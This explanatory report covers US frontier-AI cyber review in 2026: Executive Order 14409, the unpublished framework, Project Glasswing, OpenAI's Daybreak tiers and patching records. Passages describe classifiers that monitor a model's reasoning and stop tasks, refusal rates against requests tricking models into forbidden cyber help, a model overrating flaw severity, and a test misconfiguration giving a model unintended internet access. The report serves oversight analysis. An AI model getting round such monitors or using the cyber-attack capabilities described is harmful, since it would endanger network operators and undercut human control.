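# The Role of Cloud Providers, Chip Makers, Cybersecurity Companies and Banks in AI Security Oversight

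## How did companies that do not build AI models enter their review?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Few companies can build one, and the best-known American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They train each model on thousands of specialised chips, which process enormous amounts of text and code and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to a request. A model that is good at writing code tends to be good at finding mistakes in code as well. Some of those mistakes are vulnerabilities, flaws in software or hardware that an attacker can use. A defender who finds a vulnerability first can write a patch, a change that removes it. Whether defenders or attackers find it first depends a good deal on which side has the better model and how long that side has had it.

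That is the worry behind advanced model review, in which a government or outside body examines a frontier model before wide release. A review can in principle cover anything a model might do, but the American version that took shape in 2026 deals mainly with cyber capabilities, meaning the ability to find and exploit software flaws. From May 2026 the White House also brought in cloud providers, chip makers, cybersecurity companies and banks, although a review would seem to involve only the developer and the agency, and most such firms have never trained a frontier model.

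### Where the four groups sit

The supply chain of a frontier model starts with chips and ends with users. Companies such as Nvidia and AMD design the processors, and specialised manufacturers, above all TSMC in Taiwan, make most of them. The chips go into data centres. Some developers run their own, but many rent computing power from cloud providers, which often also sell access to AI models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest providers. The developer trains the model on this hardware and then distributes it. A closed model stays on servers that the developer or its cloud partner controls, and customers send requests to it over the internet. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

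Cloud providers thus appear twice in the supply chain, first renting computing power to developers and later offering the finished models to customers. Banks use the models and, like other users, also run a lot of software that someone else's model might find flaws in. Cybersecurity companies use models to protect other firms. A few also work further up the chain, including Irregular, which runs security tests on developers' models. In one such test, a misconfiguration by Irregular gave a Meta model unintended internet access, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

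Some companies that supply AI developers also build models, and some developers are designing their own chips. Nolan lists computing deals between Anthropic and four suppliers: AWS (Amazon's cloud business), Google, Nvidia and AMD. Google therefore supplies a company whose models compete with its own. Anthropic is hiring a team to design chips, Meta has been developing its own, and in June OpenAI unveiled one that Broadcom built for it. The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* points out that Nvidia also develops open models. When Nvidia or Microsoft sends people to a White House meeting about model review, an outsider often cannot tell whether they came as suppliers or as developers.

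### The May briefing and the draft

The first public record of the four groups' involvement is of a briefing on Tuesday 19 May 2026. The Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cyber policy, briefed companies on a planned executive order about advanced models. The Information reported that the developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI took part. Two people familiar with the matter told its reporters that cloud providers, semiconductor companies, cybersecurity firms and banks also sent representatives.

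This account depends heavily on those two people. In print, they named no firm from any of the four groups, and it is unclear from the report whether officials asked these firms for their views or only told them what was coming. Reuters relayed the story a day later, mentioning the three developers but not the other groups. It is reasonable to believe that the four groups were present, but there is too little evidence to conclude that they shaped anything.

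Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the draft at that stage had at least two parts, one on cybersecurity and one on "covered frontier models". It attributed the administration's change of mood to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model so good at finding vulnerabilities that the company first offered it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. Trump had planned to sign the order on Thursday 21 May. The Daily Record (2026) reported that the White House had invited executives from the major AI labs, many of them Californians with little time to arrange the trip. Trump postponed the signing, saying he thought the order "could have been a blocker".

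BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, compares the May draft with the signed order and identifies two changes in the part on model review. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model. Some industry officials wanted 14, and the signed order allows 30. The signed order also adds the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult.

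### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Most of the order concerns defending government computers, but Section 3 deals with model review.

The Secretaries of the Treasury, War (the administration's name for Defense) and Homeland Security lead the work under that section. The Secretary of War acts through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals-intelligence agency, and the Secretary of Homeland Security acts through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. They must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Secretary of Commerce (through the National Institute of Standards and Technology). Trump gave the three secretaries 60 days, which ended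 on 1 August.

Their first task was to develop a classified set of tests for measuring how capable a model is at cyber operations, and a threshold past which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting several other officials. This phrase could refer to setting the threshold, to deciding whether a particular model passes it, or to both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both, so that one official sets the standard and also applies it. Either way, the public cannot know what counts as a covered frontier model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the order does not define the term.

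The second task was to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer could ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered one, give the government access to such a model, and work with the government to choose trusted partners, the organisations that may use a covered frontier model before the public can. The government's access would come with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property and against leaks by insiders. Early access is the use of a model before its general release, on conditions that the developer sets or agrees with the government. The framework's stated purposes are to promote secure innovation and to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, such as power, water and banking. The text contains no criteria for choosing partners, and the Federation of American Scientists wants the government to publish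 some.

Section 3 ends by specifying that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), repeats the point. The clause does not remove any powers that agencies already had, and section 5 expressly preserves them. Developers can therefore still face compulsory measures, even though the framework is voluntary. In June, the government placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models under export controls, which in effect took them off the market for a time, as Forlini (2026) recounts in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

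### Thirty days before what?

The order gives the government access to models up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The Congressional Research Service also reads the text this way, and gives critical infrastructure companies as an example of such partners. Many press accounts get this detail wrong, and it is the one that concerns firms outside the AI labs. CNN wrote that the government would have access up to 30 days before models are "released publicly", and Forlini and The Standard read the order the same way.

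Under the order, the government has a covered model to itself for at most 30 days. The model can then go to trusted partners, such as a power company or a bank, which use it to look for flaws in their own systems. Public release comes after that, and the order sets no length for this middle stage, so the public may wait much longer than 30 days after the government first sees the model. The wait may also be shorter than 30 days, since a developer could agree to give the government only a week. Most newspapers left out the middle stage, which is the part of the process in which companies that build no models have a role.

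The framework that followed in August might use different wording. Reports of it speak of a 30-day "pre-release" review, which fits either reading.

### Which firms the text mentions

Section 2 brings in outside companies, which it identifies by type. It directs the Secretary of Homeland Security to ease access to cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate", for operators of critical infrastructure "such as rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities". It also directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities in voluntary collaboration with "the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure". The government later called this clearinghouse Gold Eagle.

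The order mentions banks only as an example, and the example is the small local bank that could use some help. A reader would not guess from this phrase that the largest banks in the country might have something to offer the reviewers. The order does not mention cloud providers, chip makers or cybersecurity companies, so they can be included only by inference. A cloud provider or a chip maker plausibly belongs to "the AI industry", a term that the order does not define, and a cybersecurity company could well become a trusted partner, since the purpose of early access is to strengthen infrastructure. AI developers are the only private parties that section 3 mentions for the design of the framework itself.

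A second document is more relevant to cloud providers and chip makers. On 5 June Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on the use of AI for national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI technologies, which could include sharing information and joint testing. This work concerns the security of the facilities that house models, and it gives the companies that run them no say over whether a model is safe to release.

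The choice of the Treasury as a lead department may also be connected to the banks' role. Mondaq reports that some commentators questioned the choice because neither AI nor cybersecurity is among the Treasury's core areas of expertise. It adds that participants will have to work out how the clearinghouse fits with bodies such as FS-ISAC, through which financial firms already share threat warnings. The Treasury's knowledge of banks is a plausible reason for choosing it, but the order doesn't give a reason.

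### The August framework

The White House said on Monday 3 August that the framework was complete, but has not published it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and that an official mentioned "many more" industry partners without naming them. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. Asked about this, the official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

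Outsiders know about the framework's contents from people who attended meetings or heard about them afterwards. The fullest account is Axios' *Scoop* of early August. Its sources said that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not define those capabilities or risks. It excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them once they are released. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from across the administration conduct the review, with no single office in charge. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release rather than early versions.

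If this is accurate, the framework departs from the order, which sets a threshold for cyber capability and does not distinguish closed models from open ones. An open-weight model could in theory pass the classified threshold and still fall outside the framework. The exclusion matters for the supply chain because early access makes sense only while someone can decide who gets the model, and that control ends when an open model is released.

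Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, but did not state whose employees. Nolan takes them to be the developer's own staff, which would mean that a company could not freely use its own unreleased model while the government reviews it. That seems the natural reading. If it is right, no report settles whether the limit would also cover engineers at the cloud provider hosting the model, who may have access too.

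In September, sources told Axios that companies still did not know how to approach the government, who reviews the models or how to tell whether a model is covered (*Scoop*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reviewed what remained unknown. The government has not named the trusted partners either. This gap matters most here because the list would show which banks, security companies and cloud providers have a part in the process.

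### Who attended

Without that list, the next best evidence is uneven reporting on who attended the staff-level meetings of 4 August, where officials took companies through the framework. The White House published no guest list. CNA's *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026) reported that an official confirmed the plan the day before but did not specify who would come. Reporters got names from unnamed sources. For instance, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that Nvidia staff took part.

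Isenstadt and Curi (2026) obtained a list of those who had accepted invitations to the lunch that Trump and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, held at the White House on 29 September. The list, published that morning in *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch*, may differ from actual attendance. Six companies also signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits at the White House that day. Officials met the signatories again on 3 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, which cited a White House statement.

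| 2026 | Cloud providers | Chip makers | Cybersecurity companies | Banks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May, briefing on the draft order | Present, no firm named | Present, no firm named | Present, no firm named | Present, no firm named | Two unnamed people, in The Information |
| 4 August, meetings on the framework | Microsoft, Google | Nvidia | None named | None named | Unnamed sources, in Forlini, CNN and Axios |
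| 29 September, White House lunch | Microsoft, Google, Amazon's founder | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron | Palo Alto Networks | None named | List of acceptances, in Isenstadt and Curi |
| 3 December, meeting on the accord | Google | Nvidia | None listed | None listed | White House statement, in Reuters |

The August row is weaker evidence than it looks, because Google and Microsoft both develop models and Nvidia has its own open ones. Open models were on the agenda, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is a well-known advocate of them. He had been in Washington the week before to see Trump and the Secretary of Commerce. Nvidia may have come to defend open models and not to discuss chips. The reports also differ over how many firms attended. Forlini mentions "a variety of smaller companies" besides the well-known ones, while a source told Nolan that only a handful were in the room when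 officials discussed the framework. Both may be right, since there was more than one meeting that day. A bank or a security company could have been among the unnamed firms.

The lunch is a clearer case, because AMD, Micron and Palo Alto Networks are not frontier developers and their chief executives were almost certainly not invited as such. But the lunch brought together powerful people to discuss AI policy in general, including investors and the head of NASA, so an invitation is weak evidence that a company had a role in model review. Isenstadt and Curi report 31 confirmed attendees and identify 29 people by name or post. Adding Trump and Johnson would bring the total to 31. If that accounts for everyone, no banker had accepted, and the attendee closest to banking was the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent.

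CNN names Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick among those who have headed the effort, and adds that the White House had not given any single person or office the job of dealing with the companies. Banks could have been talking to the Treasury all along, and security companies to CISA, without appearing on any guest list, so their absence from these lists is weak evidence that they were not involved.

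Firms that run critical infrastructure have had at least one announced channel into AI review since October. On 4 October Trump created the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, and gave it 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. It is to work with critical infrastructure providers as well as AI companies, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Financial services are among the sectors whose risks it will examine, Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports, and Clayton has cited how the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission handle risk as a model for governing AI. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due at the start of February 2027.

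## Why does the review need them, and what has early access yielded?

An agency can test by itself whether a frontier model finds flaws in a program and turns them into working attacks. But it depends on companies to repair the program, and companies run most of the networks where an attack would take place. Executive Order 14409 does not explain what the government wants from each of the four groups, so the case for involving them has to be based on what they can do.

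A firm might be useful to the review for any of four reasons. It may be able to block or permit the use of a model. It may see activity that others cannot. For instance, security software collects telemetry (records of what happens on the machines it runs on). It may be harmed if attackers get a capable model. Or it may be able to repair a flaw in its product, which usually only the product's maker can do properly.

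Each reason for involving companies calls for a different arrangement. A company that can repair a flaw needs the model, or at least its findings, before attackers have something equivalent. A company that can block use needs only to know whom to block and to have the legal right to do so. A company that sees suspicious activity needs somebody to report it to, and a likely victim needs a warning and enough time to act on it. Early access therefore makes most sense for firms that can repair flaws, and the government could involve the others without giving them a model.

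The ratings below are rough, and many large firms fit more than one row.

| | Can block or permit use | Sees activity others cannot | Would suffer the damage | Can repair the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers | Strong on their own servers, absent elsewhere | Strong for accounts, payments and volume of use | Moderate, since attackers target their platforms | Strong for their own platforms |
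| Chip makers | Strong before a sale, weak after it | Weak once the customer has the chip | Weak | Strong for their software, weak for the hardware itself |
| Cybersecurity companies | Weak for models, strong for attacks on customers' machines | Strong, through telemetry | Moderate, since a flaw in their products exposes customers | Strong for their own products, weak for customers' software |
| Banks | Weak, limited to their own staff | Moderate, for fraud and payments | Strong | Moderate, since suppliers write much of their software |

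Cloud providers have the best case overall. They can close accounts, they know who pays for each one, and they maintain software that many other firms depend on. However, they can block activity only in their own data centres, so they cannot stop someone from running an open-weight model elsewhere.

The case for including chip makers is the weakest, except where they repair their own products. A maker can refuse a sale, but once the customer has installed the chip, the maker normally doesn't operate it or know what it is computing. Chip makers also write and patch a lot of software, including the drivers that let an operating system use the chip. They can't rewire a chip that has left the factory, so they often have to work around hardware flaws in software.

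Cybersecurity companies watch many customers at once and can often stop an attack in progress. But if the flaw is in a customer's accounting software, the security company can only shield that software until its vendor produces a patch.

The argument for including banks rests mostly on the damage they would suffer. But hospitals and water companies would suffer too, so this doesn't explain why officials would brief banks in particular. Having a lot to lose also doesn't make a bank good at judging a model. The potential damage is a good reason to warn banks early, which is a smaller role than reviewing the model.

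### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

All four kinds of firm took part in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, so it can be used to check these reasons against practice. Anthropic's announcement of 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic. Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft are cloud providers. Nvidia and Broadcom design chips, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and JPMorganChase is a bank. The others are Apple, the network equipment maker Cisco and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

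Partners could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic expected them to test compiled programs without access to the source code and to carry out penetration tests, in which a team attacks a system with its owner's permission. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A token is a fragment of text about the length of a short word.

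Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source organisations, with $2.5 million going to two security projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The credits for running the model were worth up to 25 times as much as this cash for the people who maintain open-source software. That looks lopsided in hindsight, because maintainers turned out to be a main bottleneck.

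Partners could reach the model directly through Anthropic or through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry, so the three cloud providers were distributors as well as users. In principle they could have cut a partner off, but the announcement gives them no say in choosing the partners, so Glasswing is poor evidence about their power to block use. It provides no evidence about control over chips, because Nvidia and Broadcom took part as companies with code to check.

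On 2 June, the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) specifies that each had to meet the company's security requirements before gaining access. The new group spanned more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare organisations, as well as many vendors whose code others rely on. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total at about 200 and reported that Anthropic declined to name the newcomers, so outsiders cannot check the estimate or tell how many of them are banks.

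These criteria suggest that Anthropic chose most partners because they can repair software that others use. A patch from Microsoft protects everyone who installs it, while a bank that fixes its own code protects mainly itself and its customers. Anthropic more likely chose JPMorganChase because of the damage that an attack on the bank could do. The bank was guarded about the project. Its security chief, Pat Opet, welcomed the chance to evaluate such tools "on our own terms" in a statement quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

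### Flaws found, confirmed and patched

In the announcement, Anthropic claimed that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. In the Linux kernel, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. The maintainers of all three had patched these flaws before Anthropic described them.

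Anthropic's initial update of 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in their own software within about a month. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model.

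At one partner bank, the model helped staff stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal broke into a customer's email and made spoof phone calls. This is the only case in the update in which a partner's view of live activity mattered, as all the other partner results concern repair.

Anthropic did not report how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had patched. It explained that publishing details of unpatched flaws would put users at risk, which is fair, but a count of patches would help attackers very little.

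Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects is easier to follow because the company publishes counts for each stage. A model flags possible flaws. For each one, one of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce it, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the project's maintainers. Anthropic sends other possible flaws straight to maintainers without this check, sometimes at their request. In both cases, maintainers are notified privately and get time to write a patch before Anthropic publishes details. This is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

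| Open-source findings, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed by reviewers | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

The number of reports in May comes from Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), a mailing-list post that quoted the company's public dashboard that week. The other May figures come from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026). The November column comes from the dashboard itself, which Anthropic (2026) last updated on 2 November. The dashboard counts findings by other Claude models as well as by Mythos Preview.

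The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled between May and November, from about 6% to about 12%. The low figure in May was understandable, because Anthropic's policy gives maintainers 90 days, most reports were recent, and the company expected many more patches soon. But by 20 August, the 90 days had passed for every flaw it had reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches known in November were for those first 1,596 reports, about 60% of the reports would still have had no known patch after more than five months. Duplicate reports and unannounced fixes probably explain part of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain most of it.

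Reviewers confirmed 94% of the findings they examined, but they examined only 6,376 of almost 38,000 candidates and took the more serious ones first, so the confirmation rate may not hold for the rest. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), "true positives" include duplicates and real bugs that the maintainer will probably never fix. Some 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went directly to maintainers and may contain false alarms. In November Anthropic rightly lowered three of its totals, including the number of reports, after finding that many were duplicates of its other findings.

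The evidence on severity is better, and it suggests that the model overrates flaws. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 open-source findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. About 91% were real, but only 62% deserved one of those two ratings. About five months into the project, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported a similar result for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings.

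Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a seller of vulnerability information, has made the most detailed outside check of the counts. He compared the dashboard with the ledger in which Anthropic lists individual findings. Anthropic claimed 421 patched flaws on the dashboard, while the ledger listed 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. VulnCheck had noticed a similar mismatch in June, when the ledger listed 27 fixed flaws and Anthropic claimed 88 advisories on the dashboard. Slow bookkeeping could explain much of the gap, since Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice by the time Garrity wrote. Until the two agree, though, readers have only Anthropic's word for the larger number. Garrity also notes that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, received five findings from Mythos. Three were false alarms, one was a harmless bug and one was a real vulnerability.

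The security writer Bruce Schneier is harsher. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he calls the project a "fantastic PR move", finds something "fishy" in how few patches there are, and objects to Anthropic asking for trust while withholding details. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. His complaint about the patches has held up rather well, though part of the explanation is mundane. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they had no capacity left, and some asked it to slow down.

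Companies patch vulnerabilities faster when they own the code. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a scanning tool for businesses, customers used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities, according to the May update. This supports involving firms that can repair flaws, but it weakens the case that they need early access, because the tool ran on Claude Opus 4.7, which was already generally available.

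### What the AI Security Institute measured

Most of the evidence so far comes from Anthropic or its partners. The best outside evidence on the model's capability is *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests frontier models. In one of the institute's two kinds of test, capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at expert level, averaged over five runs with up to 50 million tokens. No model could complete a task at that level before April 2025.

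Such challenges test one skill at a time, but real attacks need many in sequence. The institute therefore built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It did not complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office network and never properly attempted the industrial part.

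A newer version of Mythos Preview did better in May. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes the institute's report that it completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. With so few attempts, chance alone could explain the rise from three to six on "The Last Ones", but a single completion is enough to show that a model can complete a test.

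These networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has a way in, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Rural hospitals and community banks may be more likely than JPMorganChase to have small, weakly defended networks, yet the first named partners were large organisations. The results only partly count against Schneier's view that Mythos is nothing special, because he was writing about finding flaws in software, while the simulations measure attacks on networks.

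### OpenAI's version of restricted access

Anthropic at first withheld the whole model from the public. OpenAI has instead released models widely but limited much of their cyber ability to approved users, through a programme called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, published on 10 August 2026, describes two levels of access. Daybreak Blue removes some filters from general models so that defenders can review code, analyse malware and respond to attacks. Daybreak Red provides models specially trained for cyber work, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, for testing systems and developing exploits.

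The gap between the levels is wide. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95% of advanced requests, such as getting around a login or building a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model it is built on, complied with 1.5%, or 2% with Blue approval. A company therefore needs Red if it wants to attack its own systems as a criminal would.

Applicants to either level go through identity checks and make legal attestations about their use. OpenAI monitors that use, and from September it also required individuals to log in with a hardware security key.

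GPT-6 Astra led to tighter limits. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, rated it the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra two days later with standard safeguards and reserved advanced cyber work for a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and companies from OpenAI's existing access programme, and that OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

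Everyone else got a more cautious model. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. It also runs classifiers, smaller programs that check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. OpenAI warned that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive work.

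OpenAI planned to widen access to Astra's cyber capabilities through Blue, but by late November it had done so only in part. According to OpenAI's help page for the programme, Blue users got fewer refusals from Astra only within an organisation that also had Red approval. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra required Red, and GPT-6 Cyber required both Red and a separate approval. Individuals could not apply for Red.

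### What a recipient owes in return

The clearest obligations are limits on use. Daybreak users may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell access or build it into anything their customers use. These limits affect cybersecurity companies, whose business is protecting other people's machines. A company that wants to put OpenAI's models into its products must go through a separate partner programme, in which OpenAI reviews its plans and helps it build and check the product.

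Recipients also have to accept monitoring. Daybreak approval does not automatically include "zero data retention", which means OpenAI keeps no record of requests and answers. A bank that searches its own systems for flaws may therefore leave OpenAI with a list of them unless it negotiates other terms. GPT-6 Cyber customers with zero data retention must set up a separate form of safety processing before they can use the model, and they can connect only from approved network addresses.

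Confidentiality has been more contentious. Anthropic's agreements with Glasswing partners included confidentiality terms, and Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, objected to them in a letter that Gizmodo quotes: "No entity should be contractually restricted from warning others". Anthropic replied that the partners had asked for the terms because they wanted assurances before sharing sensitive findings and feared that attackers would target them (Babu, 2026, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*). In May the company began telling partners that they could generally disclose their involvement and share findings with other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers and the press, as long as they followed responsible disclosure norms.

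Gottheimer was right in principle that a partner that knows of a flaw in shared software should be free to warn the other firms that use it, since the flaw endangers them all. The partners' worry was also reasonable, and the May revision sensibly addresses it by permitting disclosure without requiring it.

The duty to report back is the weakest. Glasswing partners were to share information with each other "to the extent they're able", and since May they have shared it at their own discretion. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days and published its first update after 45, but its announcement includes no such requirement for partners. On its help page, OpenAI doesn't ask Daybreak users to report what they find either. If the government's trusted partners work on similar terms, reviewers in Washington may learn little from them about what a model can do.

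### The argument over a head start

By June the two developers were deciding which defenders could use the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) pointed out that access to models had become a competitive advantage in a business that used to depend on talent, data and infrastructure. A security company with early access can improve its products before its rivals do. Fortune reported that OpenAI considers cyber defence sales a critical source of revenue, so its decisions about whom to trust are also choices among its customers.

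The many firms left out are also exposed for longer. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing to about 200 organisations, it estimated that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Restrictions on public models make the wait worse. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), many defenders were getting high refusal rates from frontier models across the industry.

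Anthropic replied in its May update that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse, so a general release would have made it much easier for almost anyone to exploit flawed software. The patching record strengthens this argument. When maintainers take months to fix a flaw, an attacker with the same model has months to find it. Garrity counted 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which suggests that other people, possibly including attackers, find the same flaws independently.

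Early access is easier to justify for software makers than for banks, because firms without the model also benefit from the patches that Microsoft or the Linux Foundation releases.

Anthropic was probably right to restrict Mythos Preview in April. But the benefit of a restriction shrinks with time, and in June Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, then shortened its estimate to 4.7 months by February. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that pace.

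A head start of less than a year is valuable only if defenders use it to fix flaws. Open-source software is short of people to write and check patches, and more early access would not change that. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a fund of $35 million in usage credits that Anthropic set up in August for groups that help maintainers. The fund is aimed at the right problem, but the credits pay for more use of the model, and maintainers still have to read the results.

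Both developers have since compromised by giving the public models with cyber safeguards and giving vetted users fewer restrictions. On 6 October Anthropic opened an enlarged verification programme with three levels of access and began moving Glasswing members into one of them. Cost has become less of an obstacle. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a starting price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of Mythos Preview's, but the company still provides the model only to organisations it has vetted. The order envisages that the government would help choose such recipients, but Anthropic and OpenAI have published entry rules of their own.

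## What can a cloud provider see and stop?

What a cloud provider can learn about a customer's activity depends on whether the customer rents machines or uses a finished model through a service such as Amazon Bedrock. In both cases the provider has the customer's account, payment method and bill.

A customer who rents machines installs and controls their own software. The provider knows which machines the customer has, how hard the chips are working and how much data moves between them, but it normally doesn't read the customer's files or programs. It can decline to open an account, limit the number of chips or switch machines off. If the provider doesn't know which program is doing harm, it can only stop whole machines or accounts.

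When a customer uses a finished model, their text passes through the provider's service, so the provider could check each request, block some and suspend an account whose requests look like preparation for an attack. The terms of the service determine how much text the provider keeps, who may read it and whether the model's developer gets a copy. Under zero data retention, investigators may have very little to examine afterwards.

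A customer can also rent machines and run an open-weight model on them. The provider then sees the chip-hours used but not the requests sent to the model, so an attacker who wants to leave no record of those requests has good reason to do this.

| | Rented machines | Finished models |
|---|---|---|
| Can observe | Account, payment, chip-hours, network traffic | Account, payment, number of requests, the text itself |
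| Can log | Usage records, which it needs for billing | Usage records, plus requests and answers if the terms allow |
| Can refuse | An account, or more chips | An account, a particular model, a single request |
| Can cut off | Machines or the whole account | Access to one model or the whole account |
| Cannot prevent | A move to another provider or to private machines | Use of a similar model somewhere else |

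### Securing, record keeping, verifying and enforcing

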